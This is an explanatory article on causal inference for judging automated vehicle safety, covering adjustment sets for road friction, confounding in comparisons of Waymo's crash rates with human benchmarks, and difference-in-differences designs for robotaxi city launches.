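Koopmann and colleagues ask four questions about an influencing factor. If the causal graph is correct, researchers can answer all four from the same 10,000 recorded situations, whereas they could answer only one with a trial of friction.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What makes roads slippery? | Low friction in 90% of rainy and 10% of dry situations | Rain adds 80 points |
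| How strongly does low friction affect critical braking? | 3.5% − 1.2%, adjusting for rain | It adds 2.3 points |
| How much critical braking does it explain? | 1 − 1.2/1.67 | 28% |
| What would slowing down achieve? | 4.0% at high speed, 0.7% at low speed, adjusting for friction | 3.3 points less |

One set of records is enough because the analyst represents each intervention by changing the calculation, without having to change anything on the road. If the records include every variable in the causal graph, no hidden factor influences two of them, and the necessary combinations of values occur in the data, the analyst can compute the result of any intervention on any of those variables.

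That last condition matters for the speed question because all the rainy traffic in this example was slow and all the dry traffic was fast. The answer of 3.3 points therefore relies on the assumption that rain affects critical braking only through friction and speed. If rain also makes braking more likely by reducing visibility, the analyst has to compare fast and slow traffic in the same weather, which these records don't allow. An experimenter who assigned speeds at random would have both fast and slow traffic in each kind of weather.

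Mistaking an association for an effect can make a system worse. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented data in which weather affects both the brightness of camera images and how well software detects objects. Detection is better in bright images, but only because of the weather. An engineer who brightened every image would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. An engineer who used a causal analysis would choose medium brightness, which lowers the share to 5.39%.

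### The adjustment set for low friction

Koopmann and colleagues used software to find a set of nine variables that meets the back-door condition for their full friction graph. The car itself could supply all nine.

| Variable | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tyre temperature | Sensor in the vehicle |
| Tyre pressure | Sensor in the vehicle |
| Tyre type | Inferred from the tyre imprint |
| Tyre's wet-grip rating | Inferred from the tyre imprint |
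| Wheel slip along the direction of travel | Electronic stability control |
| Slip angle, between the car's heading and its motion | Electronic stability control |
| Forward speed | Satellite positioning |
| Planned steering | The ADS's planning software |
| Planned acceleration | The ADS's planning software |

Weather and road surface are left out because the nine variables already block the back-door paths that run through them in this graph. The analyst also needs the brake and steer threat numbers and friction, which vehicle sensors can only approximate. Human drivers' planned steering isn't recorded, so this set suits cars with an ADS. It covers bends and junctions where no other vehicle affects the car.

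Koopmann and colleagues plan to collect data on the nine variables but leave estimating friction's effect to future work. The only effects they calculated come from their small heavy-rain example.

Whether this adjustment set is valid also depends on the graph. The first back-door condition requires that friction not influence wheel slip. But a wheel slips more easily on ice, and if the graph should have an arrow from friction to slip, adjusting for slip removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. More data alone would not reveal the mistake.

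Rare combinations of variables are a more practical difficulty. Koopmann and colleagues note that drones filming traffic may record very little rain or strong wind. They suggest controlling some variables during data collection, and think it matters less whether each combination is as common in the data as in reality. That holds for estimating the rates within each combination, but the weights P(s) still have to come from the traffic the claim is about.

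### Easy and hard roads

Researchers can also use adjustment to compare a whole ADS with human drivers. Suppose a company sends its cars mostly to easy roads, while human drivers divide their miles equally between easy and hard roads. The figures are crashes per million miles.

| | Easy roads | Hard roads | Share of miles on easy roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 6 | 50% | 4.0 |
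| ADS | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |

On the same mix of roads that humans drive, the ADS would have 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 crashes per million miles, which is 50% fewer than the human rate of 4.0. The crude comparison shows 70% fewer, and the extra 20 percentage points come from the choice of roads.

One can also weight both groups by the ADS's own mix. Human drivers would then have 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 crashes, and the ADS's 1.2 is again 50% fewer. The two methods agree only because the ADS halves the crash rate on both kinds of road. If it had 5.4 crashes on hard roads instead of 3, the reduction would be 40% weighted by its own mix and 20% weighted by the human mix. The first figure measures whether the miles the ADS has driven were safer than human driving would have been, and the second predicts the reduction if it replaced human drivers everywhere.

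Adjusting for roads doesn't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. Suppose humans drive half their miles at night, when they crash three times as often. Their crash rate of 2 on easy roads is then the average of 1 by day and 3 at night, and their rate of 6 on hard roads is the average of 3 and 9. If the ADS drives only by day, its rates of 1 and 3 are the same as those of human drivers by day, and the adjusted 50% benefit is entirely due to daylight. Assigning each trip to the ADS or a person by coin toss would have balanced both roads and hours on average, without anyone recording them.

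### Waymo's cars and the human benchmark

Waymo applies this kind of adjustment to its own fleet, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The table shows injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles, millions | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
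|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

To build the benchmark, analysts at Waymo start with police records of injury crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They then raise the human crash rate, because a national estimate suggests that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles.

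The result does not depend heavily on any one of these choices. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected human crashes, but the reduction is still 73% without it. An unmeasured difference could explain the whole result only if it made the benchmark 5.6 times too high.

Waymo's published benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, an obvious possible confounder. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, makes this adjustment for 127 million miles using detailed traffic counts. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night and in dense districts than human drivers do. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average human crash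 rate. Matching the conditions therefore makes Waymo look better, whereas in the invented example it made the ADS look worse. With adjustments for both place and time, the reduction in injury crashes was again 82%.

Night-time human crash rates also include drunk drivers, so the safety gain from a robotaxi depends on whom it replaces. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home drunk gains much more than one who would have hired a sober professional. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. Waymo also lacks the mileage data for a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers.

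Modern safety equipment explains little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

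### An independent comparison

The most thorough independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), which dealt with unreported crashes differently. ADS companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents involving several companies, 22% met or might have met that standard.

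Waymo had 64 such crashes over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Classifying crashes from their descriptions was subjective, but doubtful cases were counted as reportable, which raised Waymo's rate.

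For their San Francisco benchmarks, Teoh and colleagues use a human injury-crash rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it to only about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including its quieter parts. Waymo's own latest rate, 0.67, is about 64% lower than even the corrected figure of 1.9. Waymo's rate is therefore lower under either benchmark, but how much lower depends on which streets count as comparable.

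Injury comparisons also favour Waymo because some of its cars drive empty, with nobody inside to get hurt. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. A known or possible injury occurred in 19% of the crashes with empty cars, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars. If the rate had been 45% for both, the reduction in such crashes would fall from 75% to about 66%, by a rough calculation. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

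### Recommendations for fleet comparisons

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, give 15 recommendations for studies of this kind. The group included employees of Waymo, Cruise and IIHS as well as academics and other insurance researchers. Its main recommendations are:

- Match the definition of a crash, the unit of exposure and the driving conditions in both groups.
- If some bias may remain, show how the result changes under other assumptions, or choose the assumption that makes the ADS look less safe.
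- Prefer outcomes that the records show directly, such as airbag deployments.
- Report the uncertainty, data sources, methods and limitations, and describe the ADS and where it operated.
- Be careful about drawing conclusions on serious crashes from minor ones.
- Give crashes per mile rather than miles per crash.

Comparing rates in different units can hide a large benefit. According to Waymo, American police records for 2022 contain 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so 3.3 is the correct comparison. A fleet with a rate of 1.9 crashes 42% less often than average, but would appear no better than average if compared with the 1.9 in police records.

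Small counts can mislead in the other direction. Miller (2026), in *“Man bites dog” comes for robotaxis*, disputes a report that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. One crash makes up a third of the report's statistical case. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, killed a person in one of them and pushed that car into an empty Waymo. The Waymo plainly did not cause the death, but an analyst who removes this crash from Waymo's record must also remove similar crashes from the human record, or the comparison becomes biased in Waymo's favour.

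Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. But a type of crash can make up a larger share of the total even if it happens less often per mile. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of the benchmark's, although Waymo's rate of these crashes is 48% lower.

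### City launches as natural experiments

A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, so researchers could compare the change in crashes in each launch city with the change elsewhere over the same period. If crashes fell by 5% in the launch city and 3% in the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between cities, such as street layout, even if nobody has measured them. It assumes that without the launch, crashes would have changed by the same percentage in the launch city as in the others.

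No study of this kind on robotaxi launches appears to have been published by early December 2026. Raw city totals are a poor substitute. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. It calls this a 2.6% increase, but the increase is actually 0.4%, and the article has no comparison city to show what would have happened without Waymo.

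The fleet is probably also too small to change such totals noticeably. If robotaxis replace 2% of a city's miles and have 80% fewer injuries per mile, the total falls by 1.6%, or about 46 injuries a year. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 76 injuries between two years. Detecting the effect reliably would take around 40 launch cities and 40 comparison cities, with a year of data from before the launches and a year from after.

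Larger changes are easier to study. *The Cost of Convenience* found about 3% more traffic deaths after ride-hailing arrived in American cities, along with more driving and congestion. Other studies of Uber's entry into cities have been inconsistent. Still, city-level studies like these can detect harm from additional traffic, which a crash rate per mile cannot. If robotaxis attract people from buses or drive many extra miles empty, a city could have more crashes even though each mile is safer.

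The staggered launch dates create a further problem, which *Enhancing Urban Traffic Safety* (2024) discusses in a study of road improvements in Taipei. Cities that already have the service make poor controls if its effect is still growing. Suppose crashes in Phoenix fall by 2% in the first year of service and another 2% in the second. San Francisco launches in that second year, and its crashes also fall by 2%. Comparing the two cities that year would suggest that the San Francisco launch had no effect. Researchers should therefore compare each new city with places that have no robotaxis yet.

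### Which part of the system prevents crashes

Even a perfect comparison of Waymo with human drivers would measure only the combined effect of the whole system. Waymo's injury crashes are 96% below the benchmark at intersections but only 48% below it for front-to-rear collisions. Perhaps the cars avoid their own mistakes better than they avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. These differences don't show whether the benefit comes from better sensors, lower speeds, longer following distances or the absence of drink and fatigue.

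Adjustment could separate these factors only if they varied independently. When all the cars have the same sensors and software, there are no cautious and less cautious cars with equally good perception to compare. Software updates create some variation, but if every car receives an update on the same day, its effect is mixed with the effects of the season and of any expansion into new districts. More miles would narrow the confidence interval for the combined effect but would not separate the individual effects.

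A company that updates its cars in batches could randomise the order and compare the old and new versions fairly. A difference in hard braking might appear quickly. But at Waymo's current injury-crash rate, detecting a further 20% reduction in that rate would take about 530 million miles with each version, nearly twice the fleet's driverless mileage up to June 2026.
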